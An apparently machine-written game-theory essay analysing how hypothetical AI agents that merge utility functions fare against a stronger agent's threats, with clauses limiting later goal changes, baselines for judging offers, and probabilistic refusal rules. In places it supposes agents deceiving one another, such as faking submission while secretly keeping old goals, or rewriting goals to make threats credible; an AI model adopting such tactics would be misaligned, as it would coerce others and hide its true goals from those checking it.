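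A would still lose a lot if B left. Suppose B gets 80 thumbtacks by joining C while A fights on, and 30 by standing with A. The contract would have to penalize B by more than 50 thumbtacks for leaving, which is most of what B gets from the alliance in the first place. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that software agents have easy ways to enforce such terms, including collateral in escrow and bonds that a party forfeits if it leaves. B still needs enough wealth to stake.

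| Arrangement when C makes its threat | What A and B do | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged goal with equal weights | Both submit | 0 | 100 |
| Contract that B can leave freely | B joins C and A fights alone | 10 | 80 |
| Contract with a bond large enough to hold B | Both fight | 30 | 30 |

With a large enough bond, A may do much better than 30. If C can see that both partners will fight, it gains nothing by threatening them unless it wants a war anyway, so A may keep all 60 paperclips.

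The merger has its own advantage, because it protects A from bribes to B. Suppose C makes no threats but offers B enough help to make 75 thumbtacks if B abandons A, which would leave A with 10 paperclips. Under a contract without a bond, B accepts, because 75 is more than 60. A merged B scores the offer at 42.5 and turns it down. But a large enough offer would still win over both agents. If C could help them make more than 120 thumbtacks and no paperclips, the result would score above 60, and they would adopt C's goal without any threat.

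Economists call a contract incomplete when its terms can't depend on everything that matters. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives the example of a lender that can observe how much its borrower expands but not how much the borrower's competitors do, so the loan terms have to be the same in very different situations. A merged utility function is similarly incomplete, because it depends on how many paperclips and thumbtacks exist but not on whether the partners gave up paperclips in a good trade or under threat of war.

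A and B chose the weights with their factories in mind. Neither had considered C, but the same weights determined their response to it. Parties to a contract can go back to their own goals and argue about what to do when an unforeseen event falls outside the contract, but merged agents have no separate goals to go back to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the related danger that others may adapt their strategies to exploit an agent that has committed itself to an inflexible, cooperative course of action.

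### Would C carry out its threat?

All this assumes that A and B believe C's threat. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, show that a threatener can extract nothing if it can't bind itself and would lose by carrying out its threat. The victim refuses to pay, since the threatener would then have no reason to follow through.

Whether C would lose by going to war depends on how much it hates paperclips. Suppose C gains 1 point for each thumbtack and loses $h$ points for each paperclip, and that fighting uses up resources with which it could have made 15 thumbtacks. If it leaves the alliance alone, it scores $60 - 60h$. If it attacks, it scores $30 - 30h - 15$. War is better for C if

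$$h > 1.5$$

At $h = 2$, for example, C scores −45 from war and −60 from not attacking the alliance. So it would attack if A and B refused, and in Schelling's terms it is making a warning rather than a threat.

If C loved thumbtacks but didn't mind paperclips, it would score 60 from peace and 15 from war, so A and B could safely ignore its threat. But C could adopt a hatred of paperclips to make the threat believable, just as the agent in the game with Alice could adopt a taste for revenge. If the alliance submits, C gets 100 thumbtacks instead of 60, and its new hatred does no harm by its original goal because no paperclips are left. So a strong agent that originally wanted only thumbtacks might have good reason to turn itself into C. But A and B might refuse anyway, and the agent would then start a war that is worse than peace by its original goal.

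C could also threaten something short of war. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, consider an aggressor that can take a visible step with a small chance of causing a war, such as shooting over the victim's head. They show that this ability can let the aggressor extract a stream of payments, and possibly everything the victim has to offer, even if war would hurt both sides.

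In the example, let $p$ be the chance of war if the alliance holds out. Holding out then scores $60 - 30p$ on average, and submission scores 50, so the alliance submits when $p$ is above one third. Suppose each provocation has a 10 percent chance of starting a war. Four of them bring the total risk to about 34 percent, so the alliance submits at once if it expects at least four. At $h = 1$, a war would leave C 15 points worse off than peace, so each provocation lowers its score by only 1.5 points on average, while submission would bring it 100. A threat by C to run a series of small risks is therefore much more believable than a threat to start a war it doesn't want. By A's original goal, even certain war would be better than submission.

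Merging makes A and B stronger, which might deter C. This strength protects them mainly by making C's threats less credible. It does little to change their own decision, because with equal weights they refuse only if a war would leave more than 50 of each product. Suppose the alliance were strong enough to come out of a war with 45 of each. It would still submit to a credible threat, but C would now destroy only 15 paperclips by fighting, so C would want to fight only if $h$ were above 2. The threshold would be higher still if a stronger alliance also forced C to use up more resources in the war.

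Strength also makes the alliance a more attractive target. C wants A and B to submit because of what they can produce, and they can produce more together.

### Why C wants new goals rather than tribute

C also has to convince A and B that it will leave them alone if they comply. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances of restraint less so. Strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that coercion often fails because the targets expect to suffer whether they comply or not.

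Tribute runs into exactly this problem. If A and B hand over some factories in return for peace, C becomes stronger, keeps its reason for attacking and can demand more. Schwarz and Sonin find that a single payment rarely buys peace, but that regular payments can. Suppose C would gain 15 points by attacking and the alliance would lose 30. The alliance pays C 2 points a year starting now, and both sides value each year's payment at 90 percent of the previous year's. The payments are then worth

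$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.9} = 20$$

points in total. That is more than C would get from a war and less than the alliance would lose in one, so both can prefer to continue. For this to work, the alliance also has to believe that C will attack if the payments shrink. Schwarz and Sonin note that some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions.

Schwarz and Sonin show that such arrangements may be impossible if the parties are averse to risk, because the payments gradually shift the balance of power. This wouldn't affect A and B, which care only about averages. But in Shavell and Spier's model, payments can prevent an attack only if there is no known last period. If there is one, a threatener that gains by attacking will attack then, whatever it has received. The victim therefore won't pay in the last period, so the threatener has no reason to wait in the period before,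 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

If A and B adopt C's goal, C won't want to attack them, even in a known last period, because an attack would destroy thumbtacks and use up C's resources without removing any paperclips. A and B won't want to rebel either, because they will want what C wants. The settlement is therefore self-enforcing on both sides, as the original merger was.

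The demand also weakens a usual reason for resisting a stronger opponent. *Goliath's Curse* argues that threats against much weaker states often fail because the targets worry about their reputation, since giving in may invite more demands. In its model, a threatener could offset this by asking for less or offering something in return, but a strong one often lacks the information to do so. Merged agents that are about to adopt C's goal have less reason to worry about later demands, because C would ask them only to produce more thumbtacks or fewer paperclips, which they would then want to do anyway.

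States sometimes attempt something similar by replacing a hostile government. This is attractive, according to an essay published by E-International Relations, because a compliant or peaceful new leadership seems to remove a threat for good. The essay also mentions Iraq, where religious divisions undermined stability after the old government fell. A new government rules people who still have their own aims, whereas a software agent with a new utility function may have no part left that wants the old one.

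C can rely on this only if it can check the change. The best outcome for A and B under their merged goal would be to convince C that they had submitted, avoid the war and secretly keep making both products. They might also arrange to return to the merged goal later. If C can't read their utility functions reliably, it may do better to demand tribute, because payments are easier to verify than goals.

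### Outsiders who profit by changing the payoffs

C threatens to destroy things, but an outsider can also gain by paying people. Bono and Wolpert (2024), in *Game Mining*, give an example with two phone makers, Anonymous and Brandname, which each choose high or low output. Without an outsider, both choose high output, and Anonymous earns \$1 million and Brandname \$500,000.

An outsider offers Anonymous a contract while Brandname watches. Anonymous pays \$1.5 million immediately and later gets back an amount that depends on what both firms produce. The repayments make Anonymous nearly indifferent between high and low output, so in equilibrium it chooses high output only about two-thirds of the time. Brandname responds by almost always choosing low output, which benefits Anonymous. On average, Anonymous gains about \$500,000, the outsider makes about \$160,000, and Brandname loses about \$167,000.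 The contract works much like a visible change to Anonymous's goal, except that a third party sells it.

An outsider can leave both players worse off by offering each a contract. Bono and Wolpert describe cases in which each player gains by signing, whatever the other does, but both lose if both sign. Even without an outsider, contracts don't always lead to an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, find that inefficiency can remain when players make binding offers of payment to each other before a game, even if everyone is fully informed and contracts are free.

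The same method works for extortion. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025), the outsider threatens to reward someone. One example is a game in which the players have no conflict.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 4, Column 4 | Row 8, Column 6 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 6, Column 8 | Row 10, Column 10 |

Both players do best when Row plays Bottom and Column plays Right, which gives them 10 each. The outsider then tells Row to pay 2 euros, or else it will give Column 3 euros for playing Left. With that payment, Column would get 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so it would switch to Left and Row would get 6. Row does better to pay the 2 euros and keep 8. The outsider could have demanded anything up to 4, and if Row gives in, the outsider never has to pay Column. But the outsider must commit to the threat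 in advance, because if Row refused, it would rather keep its 3 euros.

Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25 percent of games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable to this kind of extortion. These are the games in which at least one player gets its best possible outcome in equilibrium. Games where both do are the most exposed because the outsider can target either player. An alliance that gives both partners what they most want is therefore easy for an outsider to spoil.

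A merger would defeat this particular scheme. If Row and Column each cared equally about both payoffs, Column would stay with Right, because the total is 20 from Right and 17 from Left, including the outsider's 3 euros. The outsider would have to offer more than 6 euros to make Column switch to Left. So merged agents are harder to turn against each other, although C can still threaten them together.

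Partners who keep separate goals may be able to defend themselves by paying each other. In an example from *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), two players, Row and Column, are in a game where Row normally gets 10 euros. An outsider demands 3 euros from Row and promises to pay Row 2 for making a certain move if Row refuses. Row would be tempted to make that move, and Column's response would leave Row with 6, so paying the fee and keeping 7 seems better. But Row can refuse and offer Column 2 euros to respond differently. Row then gets 9, Column gets 15 instead of 10, and the outsider loses 2.

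A can keep B loyal in this way only if it can turn paperclip production into thumbtacks at a rate of at least 2.5 thumbtacks per paperclip. If B stays and fights, A ends up with 30 paperclips instead of 10, a gain of 20, but B gives up 50 thumbtacks.

The 2023 paper also simulated players that learn by trial and error. Without a counter-offer, these players learned to refuse the outsider's demand, although refusing left Row with only 6. Refusing did better on average across Column's possible moves, so Row never learned that paying would bring a better result. The outsider lost money and should not have made the offer. The simulations use a single small game, but they suggest that extortion works best on targets that reason several steps ahead, as A and B do when they calculate what a war with C would bring.

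### Promising in advance to fight

The merged agents could try to deter C by making submission worse for themselves. Suppose they give a neutral fourth party a bond worth 25 points, which they forfeit if they ever adopt an outsider's goal under threat. Submission would then score 25, less than the 30 from war, so they would fight. If C knows this, it should leave them alone unless it prefers war.

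But suppose C makes its threat anyway. If the alliance fights, the holder of the bond gets nothing. The alliance can offer the holder 10 points to cancel the agreement, then submit and keep 40. Both do better than if the alliance had fought. C can predict this, so the bond doesn't deter C. The house buyer's bet had the same weakness.

*Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyses a case of this kind, in which a firm signs a contract with its workers to keep competitors out. The contract commits the firm to produce so much that a competitor would regret entering the market. But once a competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both gain by agreeing to produce less. If they all have the same information, the contract won't deter the competitor, because it knows the firm and its workers will rewrite it. *Financial Contracts as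 Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts such contracts with investment in capital, which a firm can't undo simply by renegotiating.

Dewatripont found an exception when the firm or the workers know something that the other side doesn't. They may then fail to agree on lower output even though it would benefit both, and this failure keeps competitors away. Gerratana and Koçkesen get a similar result in a bargaining game where the outsider who holds the contract can't see the offer its partner received. The partner owes the outsider 1 more for accepting an offer than for rejecting it, which cancels what the partner would gain by accepting a low one. If the partner asks for a discount, the outsider suspects that the offer was a good one, in which case the outsider would collect the full amount anyway. The outsider therefore refuses, so the partner can credibly reject low offers.

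This doesn't work in every game. In another of their examples, two players want to coordinate but disagree about where, and renegotiation removes the contract's whole effect. It probably wouldn't help A and B much either, because the holder of their bond would have to doubt that C had threatened them, and a threat of war from the most powerful agent would be hard to miss.

Renegotiation also explains why A fares worse under a merger than under a contract. Two parties normally change an agreement only if both consent. Moving from war to submission takes 30 paperclips from A, so A would veto it under the original goals. After the merger, A still has its veto but no longer wants to use it to protect paperclips. The move is worth 20 points to each party under the merged goal, so both consent.

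### What A should do if it expects C

In the thought experiment, C's arrival is a surprise. Suppose instead that before merging, A thinks C will appear with probability $q$. If A merges, it gets 60 paperclips when C stays away and none when C appears, for an average of $60(1-q)$. If it doesn't merge, it gets 40 when C stays away. When C appears, B joins it, and A fights alone and keeps 10. A should therefore merge if

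$$60(1-q) > 40(1-q) + 10q$$

which is true whenever $q$ is below 2/3. At $q = 0.6$, for example, merging gives A 24 paperclips on average and staying apart gives it 22. A should accept a better than even chance of complete failure, because it would also do badly against C on its own.

The result depends heavily on what would happen to an unmerged A. If C would let it keep its 40 paperclips, A should merge only if $q$ is below 1/3. In general, if an unmerged A would end up with $x$ paperclips after meeting C, the limit on $q$ is $20/(20 + x)$. The limit is lower for an agent that could defend itself well, because it has more to lose by merging.

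C should probably stay hidden until A and B have merged, even though it would have to put up with some extra paperclips in the meantime. If it acts before the merger, it can easily win over B, but A will fight. With the earlier figures of $h = 2$ and a war that uses up 15 thumbtacks' worth of resources, C would score $80 - 20 - 15 = 45$. If it waits and then threatens the merged agents, it gets 100 thumbtacks, no paperclips and no war. Since an agent like C has this reason to hide, A can't conclude much from not having seen one.

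After the merger, an outsider no longer needs to threaten the two partners separately. It could threaten to destroy only the 60 thumbtacks, which would lower the alliance's score from 60 to 30. If submission again scored 50, A would give up all its paperclips to prevent this, whereas before the merger it wouldn't have given up any. C loves thumbtacks and would be reluctant to carry out such a threat, but an outsider that disliked both products might not be.

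B has much less to fear from C. If B merges, it expects 60 thumbtacks without C and 100 with C, so by its original goal it would welcome C's arrival. This gives A a reason to bargain for more than an equal weight before merging. A could ask for a weight above 0.7, which B would probably refuse, or for a clause that forbids any later change of goal that A would reject by its original goal.

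## Clauses that limit later changes of goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström recommend a clause of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the paper that introduced Alice and the alliance. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) They argue that A should give weight to thumbtacks only if its new function also makes it unwilling to change again, except in ways that are improvements by its original goal. This protects A from C, but mostly to B's disadvantage, and it is hard to say what counts as an improvement when someone is making threats.

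### How the clause works

Call A's original goal $U_1$, its merged goal $U_2$, and the goal that someone now wants it to adopt $U_3$. Let $\Delta_1$ be what A would gain by adopting $U_3$ instead of refusing, as scored by $U_1$, and let $\Delta_2$ be the gain as scored by $U_2$. Without a clause, A changes whenever $\Delta_2 > 0$. With one, it changes only if

$$\Delta_1 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_2 > 0$$

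A can build this into its utility function by subtracting a penalty $K$ if it ever makes a change for which $\Delta_1$ is zero or less. In the alliance example, war leaves 30 of each product, and submission leaves no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, so $\Delta_2$ is 20 and $\Delta_1$ is −30. Any penalty above 20 makes A refuse, and A ends the war with 30 paperclips instead of none.

A penalty only slightly above 20 would be risky, though, because at $K = 25$, C could still persuade A to accept a goal that led to more than 110 thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues have an enormous penalty in mind. That does no harm here, because a change that this clause forbids never benefits A by its original goal, as long as A estimates the effects correctly. The agent that promised Alice a reward, however, could lose by setting its penalty too high, because it sometimes did better by breaking its word.

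The clause allows a change only if it raises the expected number of paperclips. If it also allowed changes that left the number the same, A could delete the clause when no threat was in sight, since the deletion wouldn't affect the number.

A's goal can still change under the clause. The merger halved the weight on paperclips but raised their expected number from 40 to 60, so the clause would have allowed it.

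### A chain of changes

Once A has $U_2$, it has the same reason to protect $U_2$ as it once had to protect $U_1$. If it moves on to $U_3$, it will want to add a second clause. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might do this every time. After adopting $U_1, U_2, \dots, U_n$ in turn, it would accept another function only if

$$\Delta_1 > 0,\quad \Delta_2 > 0,\quad \dots,\quad \Delta_n > 0$$

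Each change adds a condition, so each later change is harder to make than the last. Suppose A and B bring in a third partner that wants staples, and all three goals count equally. Someone then proposes a change that would add 5 paperclips and 20 staples but remove 8 thumbtacks.

| Function | What it counts | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | Paperclips | +5 |
| $U_2$ | Average of paperclips and thumbtacks | −1.5 |
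| $U_3$ | Average of all three products | +5.7 |

The clause that protects $U_2$ blocks the change, even though A's original and current goals both favour it. Measured by its original goal, A loses 5 paperclips because a later self added a clause. Miller and colleagues anticipate this problem. An agent writing $U_2$ wants its future self to serve $U_1$, so it might also limit that future self's ability to add more clauses.

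### Two partners, two clauses

Suppose A and B merge and include a clause for each partner's original goal. The alliance will then accept a new goal only if it leads to more paperclips and more thumbtacks than refusing would. Any change that passes this test also raises the merged score, whatever the weights are. The weights still determine what the factories make, but no longer whether the alliance adopts C's goal. A needed a weight above 0.7 to be safe without the clauses, but now each partner regains the veto it would have had under an ordinary contract.

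This works only if both partners adopt both clauses. Suppose A's function protects paperclips, B's protects only thumbtacks, and A refuses C's demand. If B fights beside A, the merged score is 30. If B joins C, the result is 10 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks, which scores 45. B's clause permits this because joining C adds thumbtacks, so B changes sides and A fights alone. A gets its 30 paperclips only if B's function also protects paperclips, or if the partners have built a single successor with both clauses.

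Miller and colleagues concede that the clause fits awkwardly with their paper's opening story, in which an AI gradually gives paperclips less weight. They similarly argue that coalitions produce some "conservation of preferences". A paperclip agent gives up weight on paperclips only because another agent adds some in return. When A and B merge equally, A's weight on paperclips falls from 1 to 1/2 and B's rises from 0 to 1/2, so the total stays the same. Goals may therefore change less across a whole coalition than in any one member.

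But the total is a poor guide to how many paperclips will exist, because it ignores what each agent owns. If A owned nine tenths of the factories, an equal merger would be a poor deal for A even though the weights still added up to 1. C's demand is also an exception to the pattern, since A and B would both turn against paperclips and no other agent would start to value them.

### Obeying without changing

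The clause covers only changes of goal, so it would not apply if C demanded obedience instead. C could tell the alliance to keep its merged goal but close its paperclip lines and make only thumbtacks, or face war. If the alliance would again make 100 thumbtacks, it obeys for the same reason that it would have submitted without the clause.

This is worse for C than a change of goal. The alliance would start making paperclips again as soon as it safely could, so C would have to keep watching the alliance and keep its own threat credible. But as long as C manages this, A still gets no paperclips.

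A could extend the clause to every decision that lowers the number of paperclips, but it would then lose much of what it gained by merging. In the earlier discovery example, a veto for the losing goal would bring each partner's average back down from 250 to 210. To write a clause that covers surrender but not ordinary decisions, A needs some way to tell a threat from a change in circumstances.

### What the clause costs B

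When C appears and demands a complete change of goal, the clause saves A 30 paperclips and costs B 70 thumbtacks.

As before, let $q$ be the chance that C appears. If B stays out of the merger, it gets 40 thumbtacks when C stays away and 80 by joining C when it comes. With equal weights, B prefers a merger with the clause to no merger if

$$60(1-q) + 30q > 40(1-q) + 80q$$

which is true when $q$ is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. A, however, gains by merging even without protection as long as $q$ is below 2/3. Between 2/7 and 2/3, B won't accept the clause at equal weights, and A does better to merge without it than to stay apart.

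A could also accept less weight in exchange for the clause. Suppose that when C stays away, the alliance can make one more thumbtack for each paperclip it gives up. The averages at $q = 0.4$ are then as follows.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B stay apart | 28 | 56 |
| They merge without the clause | 36 | 76 |
| They merge with the clause and equal weights | 48 | 48 |
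| They merge with the clause, and A gives up 15 paperclips if C stays away | 39 | 57 |

Under the last arrangement, both partners do better than they would apart, and A also does better than in an unprotected merger. Deals like this are possible up to $q = 1/2$. Above that, B would want more compensation than the clause is worth to A.

B would still much rather merge without the clause and get 76. B knows A would accept that, since 36 paperclips are better than 28. To get the clause, A has to convince B that it would refuse to merge without it, so A must first make another commitment.

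B loses much less to the clause if C is willing to compromise. C could propose a goal under which the alliance makes 31 paperclips, one more than a war would leave, and 69 thumbtacks. Both partners' clauses permit this. If C loses 2 points for each paperclip, it scores 7, far better than the −45 from war. B now loses only 31 thumbtacks, and it accepts equal weights whenever $q$ is below about 65 percent. That covers almost the whole range in which A would have merged without a clause.

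Whether C compromises also matters to partners who can't guess which product a third party will hate. If C holds out for everything, an alliance with both clauses always fights and each partner gets 30. Without the clauses, each would average 50, so they should leave them out. But if C compromises, each partner in an alliance with both clauses gets 31 or 69 with equal probability. That also averages 50, and neither risks getting nothing.

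### Whether B would still trust A

A clause that favours A's old goal can make A's new goal look less sincere. Suppose only A's goal has a clause, and the alliance expects to make 60 of each product. An outsider proposes a new goal that would lead to 100 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. The alliance accepts, because the merged score rises from 60 to 65 and the clause permits the change. A proposal that would lead to 30 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks also scores 65, but the clause forbids it. B can therefore expect such proposals to move the alliance only towards paperclips.

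B can prevent this by insisting on a clause of its own. B is harder to reassure if A has also limited its future self's ability to protect the merged goal. Miller and colleagues point out that others will trust an agent less if its earlier goals have made its current goal easier to change. A thumbtack agent has little reason to rely on A valuing thumbtacks if the next change could easily undo that. So to find a partner, A may have to let its future self protect the merged goal, even at a loss like the 5 paperclips in the staples example.

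The clause also complicates inspection. To apply it, A has to keep a full copy of its original goal and estimate how many paperclips each proposal would bring. If B reads A's code, it will find a working paperclip goal in an agent that claims to have changed its goal, and may suspect that A is secretly preparing to return to the old one. The partners could reduce this suspicion by building a joint successor, because B would then see what the copy is for.

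### Better off than what?

So far, the clause has compared each change with what would happen if A refused. In the alliance example, refusing meant a war that left 30 paperclips. Suppose C can instead fight a more destructive war that would leave none, and offers to let A keep 5 if it submits. The clause permits submission, because A gains 5 compared with the war. If the clause instead compared submission with the 60 paperclips A expected before the threat, it would forbid submission as a loss of 55.

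If the baseline is what follows a refusal, C can defeat the clause by making its threat worse. C decides how destructive the war will be, and has to offer A only slightly more than the war would leave. An agent with this baseline would also give in to the villain with the scanner, since he threatens to destroy everything the agent values.

Using the past as the baseline causes the opposite problem. Suppose an earthquake cuts A's expected output from 60 paperclips to 30. A friendly outsider, D, offers to rebuild the factories if A gives some weight to D's goal. The deal would bring A's expected output back up to 45, but a clause that compares this with the 60 expected before the earthquake makes A turn it down.

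The past can also be a poor guide if the coercion has gone on for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion discusses a case by Robert Nozick in which an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Most people would call this a threat, because nobody should be beating the slave in the first place, but it looks like an offer when compared with his usual day. Similarly, if C had raided the alliance every year, a promise to stop would look generous compared with the year before.

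A better baseline may be what A could expect if whoever proposes the change were absent.

| Situation | If A refuses | Before the trouble | Without the proposer | If A agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C threatens a ruinous war | 0 | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| D offers help after an earthquake | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Of the three baselines, only the proposer's absence leads A to refuse C and accept D. The philosopher David Zimmerman suggested a similar baseline for judging job offers. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a job that pays barely enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The offer is better than having nothing, but Zimmerman compares it with what the islander could get if the employer did not interfere.

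This baseline is hard to apply because A has to estimate what would happen in a world without the proposer. C could also hide its involvement by secretly wrecking the factories and then sending D with an offer of help. A would accept the offer if it blamed an earthquake for the damage.

A clause with this baseline also makes A fight a war that leaves it with nothing, when it could have kept 5 paperclips. The clause is worthwhile by A's original goal only if it has more than a 1 in 12 chance of making C drop the threat and leave A with its 60 paperclips.

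### The same choice in moral philosophy

Philosophers faced this problem when they asked what rules rational people would agree to live by. How much each side gains from an agreement depends on the starting point. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) describes two starting points that allow coercion. The economist James Buchanan's is what people would have after preying on each other and defending themselves, and Nash's is what they would get if everyone carried out their most effective threats. An unconstrained starting point can produce the kind of result John Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*.

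An early example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), shows how large this advantage can be. Luke and Matthew each claim all of some resource or none of it. If both claim all of it, they fight. Luke then gets 0, his worst possible result, while Matthew gets 1/9, which isn't his worst. With the fight as the starting point, Nash's formula gives Luke about 0.54 and Matthew 0.94. If the starting point were instead the result when neither claims anything (1/6 for Luke and 0 for Matthew), the formula would give Luke about 0.65 and Matthew 0.76. Starting from the fight therefore gains Matthew about 0.19, even though the two never actually fight.

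In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both coercive starting points. He replaces them with the proviso, a rule adapted from John Locke that forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that worsening someone's position means leaving them worse off than they could have expected to be in one's absence, and that failing to help them doesn't count. By this standard, A starts from the 60 paperclips it would have had without C, so C can't count an offer of 5 as a benefit.

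*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) defends the opposing view. It agrees that accepting a deal that makes one worse off is irrational, but compares the deal with a failure to agree instead of with never having met. According to the paper, the difference between these baselines is often a matter of life and death. A gets 0 paperclips if it fails to agree with C and 60 if it never meets C, so the two views give opposite answers about any offer that would leave A with between 0 and 60.

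Gauthier's arguments for his baseline don't easily apply to A and C. Torek reports that Gauthier thinks the threat to return to predation is unreal, because nobody would benefit from carrying it out. But if C hates paperclips enough, it prefers war with the alliance to leaving it alone, so its threat is real.

He also argues that coerced agreements are unstable. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes a passage in which he imagines someone seizing the products of his labour and then proposing a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." A person coerced in this way keeps his own aims and can break the agreement once he is strong enough. But if A adopts C's goal, it will comply willingly, so it has to protect itself before it submits.

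Gauthier himself limits the proviso to relations between equals. He accepts that a party with much better technology may gain more by coercing others than by cooperating with them, and C's position fits this description well.

The proviso may not even forbid C to attack. According to Torek, Gauthier allows people to worsen others' situations when this is necessary to avoid worsening their own, again compared with the other party's absence. Suppose that in the original war C loses 2 points for each paperclip. If A and B didn't exist, C would score 0 from their factories. It scores −60 if it leaves them alone and −45 if it attacks. War would only reduce C's loss from the alliance's paperclips, so the proviso seems to permit it. Submission would bring C 100 points at A's expense, which the proviso forbids, so C couldn't offer peace in return for surrender.

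A can still use Gauthier's baseline in its clause without accepting it as a moral rule, but it must make its choice of baseline clear before C issues the threat. Koons (1994) treats the definition of fairness as essentially a coordination problem, and uses this to criticise Gauthier's defence of his baseline. In a coordination problem, the parties do well only if their choices fit together. Suppose C offers A 5 paperclips and expects A to compare the offer with the war. If A instead compares it with the 60 it would have had without C, A will refuse and they will fight a war that C had expected to avoid.

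## Changing goals so that threats fail

A's protective clause would prevent a war only if C knew about it before making a threat and preferred peace to war. The same is true of any goal that makes an agent refuse threats. An agent might instead change its goal so that others threaten something it never used to care about. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses, the threatener harms nothing the agent originally cared about.

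### Hating to give in

The simplest change is to add a large penalty for giving in to blackmail, and to let potential blackmailers see that it has been added. Suppose the alliance of A and B faces a stronger party that loves thumbtacks and doesn't mind paperclips. As before, the stronger party scores 60 from peace and 15 from war. If it knows that the alliance would rather fight than submit, it makes no threat, and the alliance goes on making 60 of each product without incurring the penalty.

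Some threateners won't respond like this. They may miss the penalty, think it is a bluff, or have committed to fighting before they saw it. The alliance then has to fight, which leaves 30 of each product. If a share $s$ of threateners go ahead regardless, refusing gives the alliance an average score of $60 - 30s$, compared with 50 for submitting. Refusing is better by the merged goal only if $s$ is below one third. It is always better by A's original goal, because submitting leaves no paperclips.

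Refusal also helps against threats of enormous harm that are very unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a stranger tells A that he will destroy $10^{20}$ paperclips unless A gives him a thousand, and A puts the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion. The expected loss from refusing is $10^{8}$ paperclips, so A hands over the thousand, and it would do the same for anyone else who named a large enough number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A could protect itself by adopting a goal that ignores very unlikely harms when someone threatens them, and it could still guard against an equally unlikely asteroid strike.

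To write such a penalty, an agent needs a definition of blackmail. Suppose two agents have to split \$100 and get nothing if they disagree, and one has changed its goal so that any share below \$80 is a disaster for it. Its demand for \$80 looks like blackmail, unlike a demand for \$50 or a barista's refusal to sell a coffee for less than \$3.95. But in all three cases, one party withholds something until the other agrees. An agent that refused all such demands couldn't buy coffee. It also couldn't bribe an enemy to change sides, which may be well worth doing.

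A commenter on the online essay *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggested that a demand is a threat only if punishing a refusal would leave the threatener worse off than never having made the demand. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is better off than if it did nothing, so by this test it isn't making a threat, and a borrower who refuses to "give in" loses the house. This test is close to Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings.

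The test is harder to apply to agents that rewrite their goals. After its rewrite, the agent that demands \$80 really prefers getting nothing to getting \$79, so by its present goal it is only giving a warning. Under the definition in a reply to the comment, a demand is therefore also a threat if an earlier agent came to want the harm in order to make others give in. By that standard, a thumbtack lover that adopts a hatred of paperclips to frighten the alliance is making a threat, but an agent that has always hated them is not. The two could have identical utility functions, so A would have to know their histories to tell them apart.

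### Giving in some of the time

An agent that refuses every unfair demand loses a lot of deals. If it thinks \$5 out of \$10 is fair and someone insists on \$6, refusing leaves both with nothing. The essay describes a rule by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that avoids most of this loss. The agent accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander gains nothing by making it.

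If the target accepts a demand for \$6 with probability $p$, the demander gets \$$6p$ on average, which is less than the fair \$5 whenever $p$ is below 5/6. So the target accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, and the demander would have done better to ask for \$5. The target still averages about \$3.33, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing.

| Demand out of \$10 | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Target's average |
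|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | Certain | \$5 | \$5 |
| \$6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under \$5 | About \$3.33 |
| \$7 | Just under 5/7 | Just under \$5 | About \$2.14 |
| \$9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under \$5 | About \$0.56 |

In the version in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, the target subtracts a little more from the probability as the demand grows, so that greedier demands do slightly worse. This version comes with the caveat that the rule relies on theorems nobody has proved yet. Under standard decision theory, the target should accept \$1.

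*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's original explanation that the purpose isn't to retaliate, since an unfair offer "could be an honest mistake". The leniency helps when two agents sincerely disagree about fairness. If one thinks it deserves \$6 and the other thinks an even split is fair, they still reach a deal about 83 percent of the time.

One commenter had thought of a simpler rule, accepting any share of the money with a probability equal to that share. The demander again does best by offering half. But the target accepts an offer of \$4 only 40 percent of the time, and even a fair offer only half the time, so both parties lose much more.

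The same calculation works for other threats. Let the threatener get $N$ if it makes no threat, $S$ if the target gives in, and $W$ if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The threat doesn't pay if

$$p < \frac{N - W}{S - W}$$

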